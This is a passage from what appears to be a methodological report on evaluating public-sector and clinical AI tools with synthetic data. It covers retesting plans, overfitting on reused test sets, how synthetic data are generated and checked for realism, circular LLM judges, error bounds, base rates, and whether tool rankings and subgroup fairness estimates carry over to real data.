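The subgroup rule has a similar margin for chance. If the tool wrongly flags about 10 percent of cleared applications, chance alone can move the rate for a group of 400 by about 3 points in either direction, so a real gap of 4 points would often pass. A city that finds this unacceptable has to review more cases, because lowering the limit to 1 point would fail many fair tools. If the city also wants to catch more wrongful claims than before, it should add a limit on missed cases, which it can measure with the random sample.

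### Why a change reopens earlier tests

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested, because a change meant to improve the tool can make it worse. In Digital Green's training experiments, GPT-4o Mini's combined score rose from 37.2 to 51.8 percent after training on about 12,000 examples from experts. With a mixed set of 62,000 examples, some of them synthetic, the score dropped to 33.0 percent, lower than with no training. With 130,000 it recovered to 52.7 percent. A team that assumed more data would help and skipped the retest at 62,000 would have released the worst version.

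Sometimes the change comes from outside. Many tools run on a commercial model that its owner keeps updating, and Abrol and colleagues advise teams to expect changes in performance and repeat their tests. A change in how people work can matter just as much. If a clinic stops asking doctors to confirm an AI's output, errors reach the patient unchecked even though the code is the same. Even FarmerChat's free data could mean repeating the level 1 tests, because it may bring in poorer farmers with questions that the experts' examples don't cover.

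Repeating every test after every edit would halt development, so the agency should decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change. The developers of Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, wrote such a plan during the Airlock's second phase. It covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. For each type, the plan sets out a trigger, the evidence required and the person who must approve the change. Staff monitor the tool for made-up and missing content, and a change must meet the thresholds for both before it can go ahead. A new model from the same family may count as a minor change, and one that reasons differently as a major one. Such plans should also include a way to restore the previous version.

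### Reused cases and reused panels

Repeatedly testing a tool on the same cases can lead to overfitting. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes help only on those cases. This can happen even if nobody trains the model on the test cases.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a tool on the same 50 questions. Each version has a true accuracy of 80 percent, and chance determines which questions it gets wrong. The best of the 20 will typically score about 90 percent. If the gate requires 90 percent, the team has a better-than-even chance of passing without having improved the tool. On new questions, the version that passed will score about 80 percent.

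More questions reduce the effect of luck, which is one reason to trust a comparison on Digital Green's 1,197 questions more than one on 50. But a larger test set doesn't help if all its cases leave out the same thing. MHRA warns that a dataset can lose its value as an independent check if developers also use it to build the product. Digital Green has published its questions and answers, which helps other researchers, but developers may well train future models on them before anyone uses them for testing.

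Panels also become less useful with repeated use. Members who ask for a button and get it naturally like the next version more. With practice, they also stop noticing what confuses a newcomer. Digital Green guards against a related problem, that reviewers may grow stricter or more lenient over time, by slipping answers they have already scored into the queue. These repeats make up 10 percent of the queue, and two reviewers independently score 20 percent of all answers. Such checks show whether the reviewers are consistent, but not whether somebody outside the group would agree.

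The remedy is to hold back some cases and some reviewers. Developers can use one set of cases every day while someone outside the team keeps a second set for the gate. Once the second set has been used at the gate, developers can add it to their everyday cases, and the next gate needs a new set. A few panel members should stay throughout, because they can tell whether a fix solved the problem they reported, but only reviewers who are new to the tool should score it at the gate. The D-Hub's developers could have done this without recruiting anyone else by saving six of their twelve evaluators for the last cycle.

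Held-back cases should also come from a later month or a different office, since cases from a single batch share its peculiarities. In a similar check, the kidney model's researchers corrected for the problems their silent run had exposed, then tested the model on two independent sets of silent-run cases, where it scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

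## How are synthetic test data made, and how is their realism checked?

Most testers make synthetic data by writing rules based on published statistics, fitting a model to real records, or describing the records to an LLM and asking it to generate some. Each method leaves out some cases, and testers can't find a fault that only those cases would reveal.

### Rules and published statistics

Synthea is an open-source program that generates medical histories without using any patient's record. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, describe how it produced a population for Massachusetts. The program starts with census figures for each area, such as ages, incomes and education, and creates residents to match. It then runs each resident through modules, which are flow charts with a probability at each branch.

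In Synthea's module for ear infections, a child's chance of infection depends on age. A sick child sees a doctor and has a certain chance of getting an antibiotic or a painkiller. Synthea had 38 such modules at the time. The care they simulated came from clinical guidelines, and the outcomes came from published research or clinical experts.

This method doesn't expose any patient's record, and it works even for a service that doesn't exist yet. For example, a city planning a new benefit could generate synthetic applicants from census figures and the eligibility rules. But the data contain only what somebody thought to include, so no applicant will misread a question unless a rule allows it.

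### A model fitted to real records

Simulacrum is a synthetic version of England's cancer registry, which covers over 98 percent of people diagnosed and treated for cancer there. Its makers used a Bayesian network, which builds each record through a series of linked draws, according to *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025). A simple network for cancer might draw a patient's age and sex, then a cancer type found in real patients of that age and sex, then a stage that suits the type, and then a treatment that suits the stage. The synthetic data lose any link the network leaves out. For example, if treatment depends only on stage, synthetic patients of 85 will get as much chemotherapy as those of 50 at the same stage.

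Neural networks can learn links in the data that nobody specified. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces records and another classifies records as real or generated. Training them against each other improves both. An autoencoder compresses real records into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the records from those numbers, so feeding it new numbers produces new records.

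Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, trained a model on the histories of nearly a million people with diabetes in Andalusia. Each history was an ordered list of visits with the patient's age and diagnoses. The real cohort included only people whose sex and age at diagnosis were correctly recorded. In each run, the researchers generated 800,000 artificial patients, then deleted any without a diabetes diagnosis or a recorded sex. These filters are reasonable for studying diabetes, but the resulting data can't be used to test how a tool performs when a clerk leaves those fields blank.

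Fitting the model requires access to real records, but the organisation that holds them can fit it and give outsiders only the synthetic data. The model will also have the same gaps as the records it was fitted to. Amsterdam's training data, for example, lacked applicants who had not been investigated.

### An LLM with a data dictionary

In Wisconsin, local teams review deaths from drug overdoses to find ways to prevent more. They gather the facts largely by hand from coroners, ambulance services, prisons and other agencies. *Designing a Substance Misuse Data Dashboard for Overdose Fatality Review Teams* (Pisani, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a dashboard for a research database that already links many of these records. The designers filled the prototype with invented patients to protect privacy while they worked on it.

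They gave GPT-4 the database's data dictionary, which lists the fields, and summary figures on the patients' demographics, with instructions to work through the variables step by step. They first generated 20 rows to check the quality, then records for 300 patients. Finally, they used a commercial program to train a GAN on those 300 records and expanded the dataset to 1,273.

The last step added synthetic patients but no information about real ones, because the GAN learned only from GPT-4's output. If GPT-4 had generated too few patients with a second overdose, the larger dataset would probably have underrepresented them too.

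The same summary figures can also fit very different datasets. Suppose half the patients are women and 20 percent of all patients have overdosed before. Those figures fit a dataset in which 20 percent of each sex has overdosed, but also one in which 40 percent of the women and none of the men have. Unless the prompt includes the link between sex and overdose, the LLM has to base it on its training data rather than on Wisconsin's records, though the result may still be accurate.

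This may not matter much for testing a layout. All seven review leaders whom Pisani and colleagues interviewed about the prototype thought it looked easy to navigate. One pointed out that the database covers only people who have been to hospital, so it may not represent everyone at risk of an overdose. That is a serious gap, and spotting it didn't require accurate numbers. The dashboard also included a score for the risk of readmission or death within 30 days, but no one can tell from invented patients whether such a score picks out the right people.

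| Method | What it needs from real data | What it can't be relied on to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Published totals, guidelines, expert estimates | Anything without a rule, especially departures from good practice |
| Fitted model | Access to individual records | Rare cases, and people or facts missing from the records |
| Prompted LLM | A list of fields and some summary figures | Local relationships that the prompt doesn't mention |

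All three methods tend to produce data that are too tidy. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a tool that checks whether cancer patients qualify for early drug trials. The developers tested it on invented case histories, and they acknowledge that facts are harder to extract from real medical notes, which are repetitive, contradict one another and vary widely in quality.

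### Checks against real data

Testers with access to some real data can measure fidelity. The simplest check compares one variable at a time. For a categorical variable, Ortuño and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares, halve the total and subtract it from 1. If the real shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent and the synthetic shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the differences total 20 percentage points, half of which is 10, so the score is 0.90.

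Synthetic data can score high even when a group is missing. If 1 percent of real applicants are refugees and the synthetic data replace them all with ordinary residents, the score is still 0.99. Another common check measures whether the synthetic data use only categories that exist in the real data, and these data would get a perfect 1.0. Generators do lose rare categories, so *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds every real category missing from the synthetic data and retrains part of the generator to restore it.

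The next check compares relationships between pairs of variables. Testers usually calculate the correlation for every pair in both datasets and average the differences. As before, the average can hide a large error. A dataset with 20 numerical variables has 190 pairs. If the correlation between income and benefit paid is 0.6 in the real data and zero in the synthetic data, but the other 189 correlations match exactly, the average difference is about 0.003 and the score is 0.997. For a tool that advises on benefits, that one pair may be the most important in the dataset, so testers should also check the most important pairs individually.

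Pairs can also match overall but not within a group. Kidney disease might follow diabetes sooner in men than in women, and a synthetic dataset could reproduce the average delay but not this difference. When Ortuño and colleagues analysed men and women separately, they found inconsistencies that their standard scores had not shown. Similarly, Simulacrum's totals closely match the real registry's for general groups of cancer patients, but less so for analyses that combine many variables and for specialised groups, which are often where a new tool most needs testing.

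Another check is to train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data that the generator never saw. If it does about as well as a model trained on real data, the synthetic data have kept the patterns needed for that prediction. The diabetes data passed this test for predicting chronic kidney disease. Yavo and colleagues ran the same test with eight kinds of model on records of credit-card clients, incomes and heart disease, and most results were close to those from training on real data.

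On the heart data, several simple models did better after training on synthetic patients, by 5 to 8 percent in some cases. The real patients included both tight clusters and isolated outliers, and this unevenness was about a fifth as large among the synthetic patients. Yavo and colleagues think the smoother data helped the simple models find general patterns. But data that is excellent for training can be poor for testing a finished tool, because testers need the outliers, which the tool is likely to get wrong.

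### Why more privacy usually means less fidelity

Suppose a registry contains one 34-year-old woman with a rare cancer in a small town. A synthetic dataset that reproduces her age, cancer and town is accurate, but her neighbours may recognise her. To protect her, the generator has to blur or drop that combination, and testers can then no longer try the tool on a case like hers. But a less accurate depiction may not protect people in small groups. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that poor synthetic depictions of such groups raised the risk of identifying someone in them.

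One form of protection is a distance filter. Yavo and colleagues called a synthetic record unsafe if it was closer to any real record than that record's nearest real neighbor was. They kept replacing unsafe records until their share fell below a chosen limit.

With a limit of 20 to 30 percent, the filter improved the GAN's data on credit and heart disease, apparently because it removed near-duplicates of typical people. Stricter limits made the data worse again. Yavo and colleagues suggest that a strict filter pushes too many records away from the middle of the data, where most real people are, towards the sparse edges. In one exception, the autoencoder's heart data matched the real categories best under a limit of only 0.5 percent. Testers therefore have to measure how a filter affects their own data.

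A distance filter guarantees nothing, and at a limit of 20 percent up to a fifth of the records may still be unsafe. Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one person's record, and let *K* be the process that turns either into synthetic data. For every set of possible results *S*, the process must satisfy:

$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D') \in S] + \delta$$

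If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent, so an outsider learns very little about whether that person was in the data. If ε is 3 instead, the probability could rise twentyfold. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of the protection from the label "differentially private" unless they also know ε and δ.

Developers achieve the guarantee by limiting how much any single record can influence the training and by adding random noise. A pattern shared by 50,000 people easily survives this, but one shared by five mostly disappears, because the method is designed to stop a few records from making a visible difference.

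Some organisations deliberately make "low-fidelity" synthetic data, which keep the columns, the types of value and the spread of each column, but not necessarily the relationships between columns. *Discussing Data*, by Nollett, Lugg-Widger and colleagues, reports a UK consultation on such data with 37 members of the public. The participants wanted data owners to state clearly that the data are suitable for training people or writing code, but not for answering research questions.

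A similar limit makes sense when testing decision-support tools. Low-fidelity data can show whether a tool reads a file properly and handles an empty field, but testing a tool that ranks applicants by income and household size requires data in which the two are realistically linked.

### Plausible patients with implausible outcomes

Chen and colleagues gave Synthea a harder test than comparing ages and incomes. For 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts, they calculated four measures that American health authorities and insurers use to judge the quality of care. One concerns chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Few synthetic patients met its official definition, so the researchers also tried a broader one.

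| Measure | Synthetic | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened for colorectal cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of a COPD admission (official definition) | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, with the broader definition | 4.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

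Elsewhere the paper gives different figures, 63 percent for screening and 5.7 percent for the broader COPD measure, without explaining the discrepancy. With either set, Synthea was fairly good at reproducing whether patients got a service, at least at the national level, but poor at reproducing what happened to them afterwards.

The zeros have different causes. Only 207 synthetic patients had a hip or knee replaced that year. At the real rate, about six of them should have had complications, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 450. Synthea's modules used a code for only one of the eight complications that count, pneumonia. Chance can't explain the blood pressure result, because none of the 241,311 patients with hypertension ever got it under control. Chen and colleagues suspect the same of obesity, which affected 62.6 percent of adults in the synthetic population, compared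 with 23.3 percent in the state.

The real rates come partly from insurance claims, which record care differently from the medical records that Synthea imitates, but that difference can't explain a gap between 70 percent and zero. The underlying problem is that the modules simulate care that follows guidelines, while real care often falls short of them, which is why quality measures exist. The study is from 2019 and later modules may be better, but anyone using a rule-based generator should still check for this kind of fault.

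A tool meant to find patients with uncontrolled blood pressure could get a perfect score on these data by flagging everyone diagnosed with hypertension. In Massachusetts, roughly three out of four of those flags would be wrong.

The comparison was informative because the quality measures weren't among Synthea's inputs. The synthetic residents' average age was also close to the real one, 40 compared with 39.1, but Synthea had used census ages to create them, so that match mostly shows that the program followed its instructions. Similarly, checking the overdose data against the summary figures in the prompt would test only whether GPT-4 had followed the prompt.

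Some tests do not need accurate outcomes. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* used Synthea to create 500 synthetic women and test whether a pregnancy-monitoring system could combine several streams of data without mixing up the patients. The paper states that the synthetic data are no evidence of clinical validity.

### What experts can and can't see

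Without real data, testers have to rely on people's judgement, as the D-Hub's developers did for their realism rating. The spot-checks that practitioners described to Kapania and colleagues also rely on it. One practitioner called validation "subtle work" that depends on intuition. Another generated a dataset and scrolled through it to see whether it made sense. People on the same team didn't always apply the same standard, and one practitioner said colleagues didn't want to validate data at all because of urgent deadlines.

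Reading through synthetic data can still catch big mistakes. One practitioner wanted test prompts about a range of cultural identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example that mentioned Mexican food had overridden the rest. A reader would notice this within a minute because the fault is in every record. But someone scrolling through a dataset would not notice that a group making up 4 percent of real applicants makes up only 2 percent of the synthetic ones.

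Philips inspected its synthetic data more carefully in the AI Airlock. Its product, AutoImpression, uses an LLM to write the summary of a radiology report. To test such a product on more varied cases, Philips had an LLM write 4,000 synthetic reports. The LLM followed the format of real reports from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records, but invented new findings.

Software then extracted the diagnosis codes from both sets, and several codes appeared only in the synthetic one. MHRA interprets this as the variety that Philips wanted. It could be, if those codes represent real diseases that were absent from the real sample by chance. But some might be findings that make no sense for that kind of scan. Counting codes can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to read the reports.

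Two experienced radiologists scored the similarity between 20 real reports and their synthetic counterparts from 1 to 5, and also rated each report on its own. Their scores showed no significant correlation except on how professional the language of the real reports was. There the correlation was negative (−0.52), so when one radiologist gave a higher score, the other tended to give a lower one. MHRA suggests that there were too few reports or that the radiologists needed more training in scoring. One radiologist found five levels too many and kept going back to change earlier scores.

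Philips had planned to calibrate its automated measures of similarity against the radiologists' average scores. But the two radiologists' scores were unrelated, so their average was a weak standard. The automated measure of medical meaning correlated at 0.39 with that average (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.71).

One radiologist also said in a feedback session that the synthetic reports were impossible to tell from the real ones. This is encouraging, but it isn't a measured result. A proper test would shuffle the 40 reports, have a radiologist guess whether each one is real or synthetic, and count the correct guesses. Random guessing would get about 20 right.

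Even a perfect result would show only that each report is believable by itself. A radiologist reading about one broken wrist can't tell that the dataset contains three times too many broken wrists. Similarly, a doctor would find any one of Synthea's patients with stubbornly high blood pressure believable, and the fault appears only when someone counts all 241,311.

### LLM judges and circularity

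Two radiologists can't read thousands of reports, so Philips also used an LLM judge, which is an LLM that grades the output of another AI system. The judge scored summaries from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Both radiologists then reviewed 70 summaries with the judge's scores and said whether they agreed with each score, which gave 140 decisions for each quality.

| Quality | Decisions agreeing with the judge | Share |
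|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 | 84% |
| Groundedness (the report supports the summary) | 109 of 140 | 78% |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 | 75% |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 | 65% |

The figure for completeness is low partly because the judge and the radiologists defined it differently. When a summary left something out, the radiologists counted it as incomplete, while the judge tended to mark it down for groundedness. The judge also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended a next step, even when the recommendation was inappropriate. Some summaries recommended surgery, which radiologists wouldn't normally suggest.

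Agreement of 75 percent on accuracy is limited evidence that the judge can tell good summaries from bad ones, because it gave high scores, such as 9, to most summaries. If three quarters of the summaries deserved a 9, a judge that gave every summary a 9 would also agree with radiologists 75 percent of the time. A more useful figure is how many of the bad summaries the judge gives low scores.

To test the judge, Philips consulted radiologists and then put deliberate errors into 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, such as swapping left for right or one organ for another, to make 100 altered versions of each set. MHRA's report doesn't give the number of errors the judge found. It notes only that the methods need work to better identify clinically significant errors.

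MHRA's larger concern is circularity, which means checking a system with data or judges that share its assumptions. When one LLM grades another, the grade may reinforce an error instead of exposing it. Two LLMs trained on similar text may both have learned that a good summary ends with a recommendation, so one adds a recommendation and the other gives the summary a higher score for it. The scores for inappropriate surgery may be an example. Philips ran the judge ten times on the same summary, which measures how much its scores vary but doesn't reveal mistakes that both models share.

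The Philips test was circular in another way because, according to MHRA, the LLM, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had been trained on MIMIC-IV, the same database Philips used as the basis for the test. An LLM trained on the real reports may imitate or summarise them better than it would reports from another hospital.

Tests on synthetic data can be circular even without an LLM judge. The developers of TrialTriage acknowledge that their test cases weren't fully independent of the rules they had built into the tool. If they misread one of a trial's entry conditions, the rule and the test case may both contain the misreading, and the tool would then pass. One practitioner interviewed by Kapania and colleagues accepted synthetic records when the model that made them was more than 90 percent confident in them, and recognised that this was circular.

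Using a different company's LLM as the judge helps somewhat, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same text. It is better to check the synthetic data against evidence that was not used to make it. Chen and colleagues did this with published quality measures, and testers can often do the same without access to individual records. For example, a city could give its generator the published ages and household types of benefit claimants but hold back the published share of applications that are incomplete. If 15 percent of real applications are incomplete but only 1 percent of the synthetic ones are, the city knows before anyone tries the tool that its test is too easy.

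## What does a good score on synthetic data say about real performance?

Suppose a city tests two tools on synthetic benefit applications. Tool A gets 90 percent of them right and tool B gets 84 percent right. Tool B also crashes whenever an applicant has no fixed address. The city might conclude that A will get 90 percent of real applications right, that A is better than B, or that B has a fault.

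The conclusion about A's level of performance requires the most realistic data, because the synthetic applications have to match real ones in everything that affects how often A is wrong, including how common each kind of application is. The ranking can still be right with less realistic data, as long as the flaws help or hurt both tools about equally. To establish the fault, the city needs only one application that it could actually receive.

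### How far apart the two error rates can be

Testers can score each answer with a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). A tool's error is its average loss. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a general limit on how much that error can differ between real and synthetic cases:

$$|E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{synthetic}}| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here *P* is the distribution of real cases with their correct answers, and *Q* is the synthetic equivalent. TV is the total variation distance, which *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. An event is anything true of some cases and false of others, such as "the applicant is over 60 and rents".

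When every answer is either right or wrong, the error rate is the probability of the event "the tool gets this case wrong." The error rates on synthetic and real data therefore can't differ by more than the largest difference in probability for any event.

For a single column of categories, this distance is 1 minus the score that Ortuño and colleagues calculated, so a column that scores 0.90 has a distance of 0.10. But small distances in many columns can produce a large distance between the full datasets. Suppose an application has 20 unrelated yes/no fields, and in each one "yes" is the answer in 50 percent of real applications and 60 percent of synthetic ones. Every column scores 0.90, yet the distance between the full datasets is about 0.34, even if the right answers depend on the fields in the same way in both. If a tool's error rate is 10 percent on the synthetic applications, we can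 then conclude only that its real error rate is no more than about 44 percent.

Asiaee and colleagues point out that the only things that matter are the right answer and the fields the tool uses. If the tool reads five of the 20 fields, the distance falls to about 0.18. Their generator therefore focuses on reproducing the fields that matter for one chosen prediction.

Nobody can estimate the distance without real cases, and testers who had enough of them could run the tool on them instead. About 400 real cases with known answers would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10 percent to within 3 points. Estimating the distance would take far more, because 20 yes/no fields have over a million possible combinations to compare. The guarantee therefore adds little by the time testers have enough real cases to calculate it.

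### When the base rate is wrong

The base rate is the share of cases that have the property the tool looks for. Suppose a tool catches 70 percent of bad applications and clears 70 percent of good ones. Its developers test it on 1,000 synthetic applications, half of them bad, but only 7 percent of real applications are bad.

| | Half are bad | 7 percent are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad applications | 500 | 70 |
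| Bad applications flagged | 350 | 49 |
| Good applications flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 15% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 70% | 70% |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, about 85 percent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The limit on the error rate doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the average over all cases and not to the flagged cases alone.

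If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of bad cases caught and *c* the share of good cases cleared, the share of flags that are right is:

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

Developers who don't know the base rate can at least report this figure for several plausible ones. For the tool above, it is 37 percent if 20 percent of applications are bad, and less than 5 percent if 2 percent are. These figures hold only if the tool still catches 70 percent of bad cases in real use, which may be optimistic if the synthetic bad cases are more blatant than real ones.

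### Estimating the true error

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, tried to get a better estimate by combining a generator with a few hundred real cases. Their method divides all possible cases into regions, each centred on one real case, and fills the regions with synthetic cases. It searches for synthetic cases that the tool gets wrong in the regions around real cases that the tool also gets wrong. Synthetic mistakes near a real case that the tool gets right add nothing to the estimate.

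With unlimited data, the result behind the method is:

$$E_{\text{real}} \ge E_{\text{synthetic}} - \sum_i p_i d_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of real cases in region *i*, and *d_i* is the average difference between the tool's loss on a synthetic case and its loss on a real case in that region. If the synthetic error is 20 percent and these differences average 8 points, the real error is at least 12 percent. With limited data, the method subtracts more to allow for chance.

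One test used a neural network that predicts which customers of a Portuguese bank will open a term deposit. The network's true error was 10.5 percent. The table gives the range across three kinds of generator.

| Data used to fit the generator | Plain error on synthetic customers | Lower limit from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 35.5–46.5% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Training set | 11.1–13.8% | 8.2–9.0% |
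| Large reference set | 14.1–19.2% | 9.2–9.5% |

The plain error is very large when the generator learns from the small sample. That sample also had the wrong base rate, since 40 percent of its customers had opened a deposit, compared with 11.7 percent of all customers. Records of past investigations, like Amsterdam's, can be misleading for the same reason.

The worst estimate, 46.5 percent, varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, which could easily mislead a tester into trusting it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that synthetic data come from an estimated distribution, and ordinary confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in estimating that distribution. Generating a million more customers therefore makes the interval narrower without bringing it closer to the true value.

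The new method did much better, but it depends on assumptions that testers may be unable to check. In theory, the real cases must be a random sample, and synthetic cases must fall into the regions in the same proportions as real ones. The method still worked in the bank test, even though the sample was not random and the method takes the proportions from the generator. However, some settings produced a "lower limit" above the true error, and Hoang Thanh and colleagues identified the good settings by comparing the results with that true error. In their main experiments, they also fitted the generator to the same large dataset from which they calculated the true error. A tester with only a few hundred cases has neither a known true error to compare against nor a large dataset for fitting the generator.

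Even when the method works, it gives only a lower limit on the tool's error. Suppose an agency learns that the error is at least 9 percent. If its stage gate allows up to 5 percent, it can reject the tool. If the gate allows up to 10 percent, the agency still doesn't know whether the tool passes.

### Five hospital studies, done twice

A generator fitted to plenty of real records can give good estimates of the level of real performance. In *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues (2020) used synthetic patients to repeat five studies from a hospital in Haifa. MDClone software generated these patients directly from the records each study used. The researchers generated five synthetic datasets per study, and for three studies they also generated 1,000 to measure how much the results varied.

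Results from synthetic data were closest to those from real data in large groups. One study compared two kinds of insulin in 4,677 patients. In all 1,000 synthetic datasets, as in the real one, patients with low levels of the blood protein albumin had a higher risk of dangerously low blood sugar on one insulin than on the other. On average, the risks estimated from synthetic data were within 0.6 percentage points of the real ones.

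Small groups were harder to reproduce accurately, partly because MDClone removes values that could identify someone. Another study measured the share of patients on blood thinners who also got a drug to protect the stomach. In two small groups of surgical patients over 65, the synthetic figure ranged from 10.5 percentage points too low to 8.5 too high. In a third study, of kidney injury after scans, the rate for patients with diabetes who had an MRI was too low in all five synthetic datasets.

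Reiner Benaim and colleagues note that even the poor estimates in the kidney study fell within the real data's confidence intervals. That is a weak test for small groups because their intervals are wide, and each group of MRI patients had only about 20 kidney injuries. The studies also compared averages over many patients. Accurate averages are not enough for a tool that advises on one patient at a time, because it needs the right combination of facts in each record.

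### Whether rankings carry over

Rankings need less fidelity in practice because unrealistic data often make a test easier or harder for every tool at once. This doesn't follow from the limit on the error rate. In the worst case, the data could understate one tool's error rate and overstate the other's, each by the full distance between the synthetic and real data, so the order is certain only if the gap between the tools is more than twice that distance.

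In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with drone images. They had only 76 real images of debris on roads, so they used an image generator to add debris to other real drone footage. People checked the results and marked the debris in 200 synthetic images. The researchers then used four AI models to detect debris in both sets. The F1 score below combines the share of debris a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

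| Model | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per real image | False alarms per synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

Every model scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, but the models ranked in the same order. Zhi and colleagues checked whether this depended on having more synthetic images than real ones by drawing 76 of the 200 synthetic images at random, 10,000 times. Gemini came first every time, and the full ranking matched the one from real images in 71 percent of the draws. The other three models' scores were too close for the researchers to rank them with confidence, even on the full sets. The study therefore supports choosing Gemini but gives little basis for choosing among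 the others if Gemini is too expensive.

The models' false alarm counts were also much closer on synthetic images than on real ones. LocateAnything raised about a quarter as many false alarms as Qwen3-VL on real images, but almost as many on synthetic images. A highway agency that has to send a crew to every alarm would care about the gap on real images.

The paper's second test ran four detectors of people and vehicles on 1,610 real images and 446 synthetic ones made with a different generator. This time, all four scored higher on the synthetic images. Faster R-CNN, the best detector on real images, came last on synthetic ones, which reversed three of the six pairwise comparisons. On real images, it had led the last-placed detector by only 2.2 points out of 100, and the researchers didn't measure how much of that lead was due to chance.

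A separate check found that the synthetic images had far fewer small objects than real images of the same scenes. In the water-rescue images, only 0.35 percent of synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real ones. This may have affected the ranking, but Zhi and colleagues don't claim it did. Since scores fell in one test and rose in the other, testers can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting a standard amount.

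Rankings of text tools show a clearer pattern. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied tools that look up passages in a set of documents and have an LLM write an answer from them. They ranked the tools on questions from people and again on questions GPT-4o had written from the documents. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With four tools, a tau of 0.67 means that five of the six pairs are in the same order.

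When the tools differed only in how they looked up passages, tau averaged between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures of answer quality. When they used different LLMs, agreement was much weaker, and some rankings were partly reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than people's, and that this affects LLMs differently depending on their writing style. GPT-4o, one of the LLMs compared, may also have had an advantage on questions in its own style.

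This fits the idea that rankings hold when flaws in the data affect every tool alike. Two versions of one tool usually have similar weaknesses, so synthetic data are a reasonable way to choose between them. An agency comparing products from different companies should be more careful, although rankings can hold even when the tools aren't nearly identical. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) tested methods of finding a suitable AI agent for a task. Keyword search did worse than methods that match by meaning on both synthetic and realistic requests, though all the methods scored lower on the realistic ones.

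### Fairness tests for small groups

A fairness test compares a tool's performance across groups, and the smallest groups are the hardest to test. If a tool is wrong for 10 percent of a group and the test set contains 40 members of that group, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points in either direction. Generating thousands of synthetic members looks like an obvious solution.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, used synthetic intensive-care records to estimate how well models predict death or a long stay. They divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each group, 80 percent of the real records served as the reference and the other 20 percent as a small test set. A synthetic test set as large as the reference estimated performance more accurately than the small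 real one in 72 to 84 percent of groups.

This is impressive, but the generator was trained on the reference records, so a hospital with only the small set couldn't have built it. The experiment shows that synthetic patients can stand in for a large set of real ones that somebody else holds, but not that a generator can turn 40 patients into reliable evidence about thousands.

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, the same researchers (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) then ranked groups by how well a model detected COVID-19 in their chest scans. For seven groups with enough data, synthetic scans gave the same order as a large real set, while a small real set gave a noticeably different one. Synthetic scans also gave better estimates of the model's performance on groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set. For larger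 groups, the small real set was about 2.5 times as accurate as the synthetic scans.

Again, much of the reference data probably came from the generator's training set, which made up about 70 percent of the pool from which the researchers drew the reference. Synthetic scans of "women over 80" also may not look much like scans of real women over 80. When the researchers asked for a patient in one of five age bands, a separate model recognised the right band only 33 to 37 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, although that model may be weak.

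Organisations often have many records but don't know their clients' ethnicity. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, propose joining two datasets. For example, a bank may have its customers' occupations, savings and loan outcomes, while a census has occupation and race. A generator can use occupation to link the two and produce synthetic customers with all four attributes.

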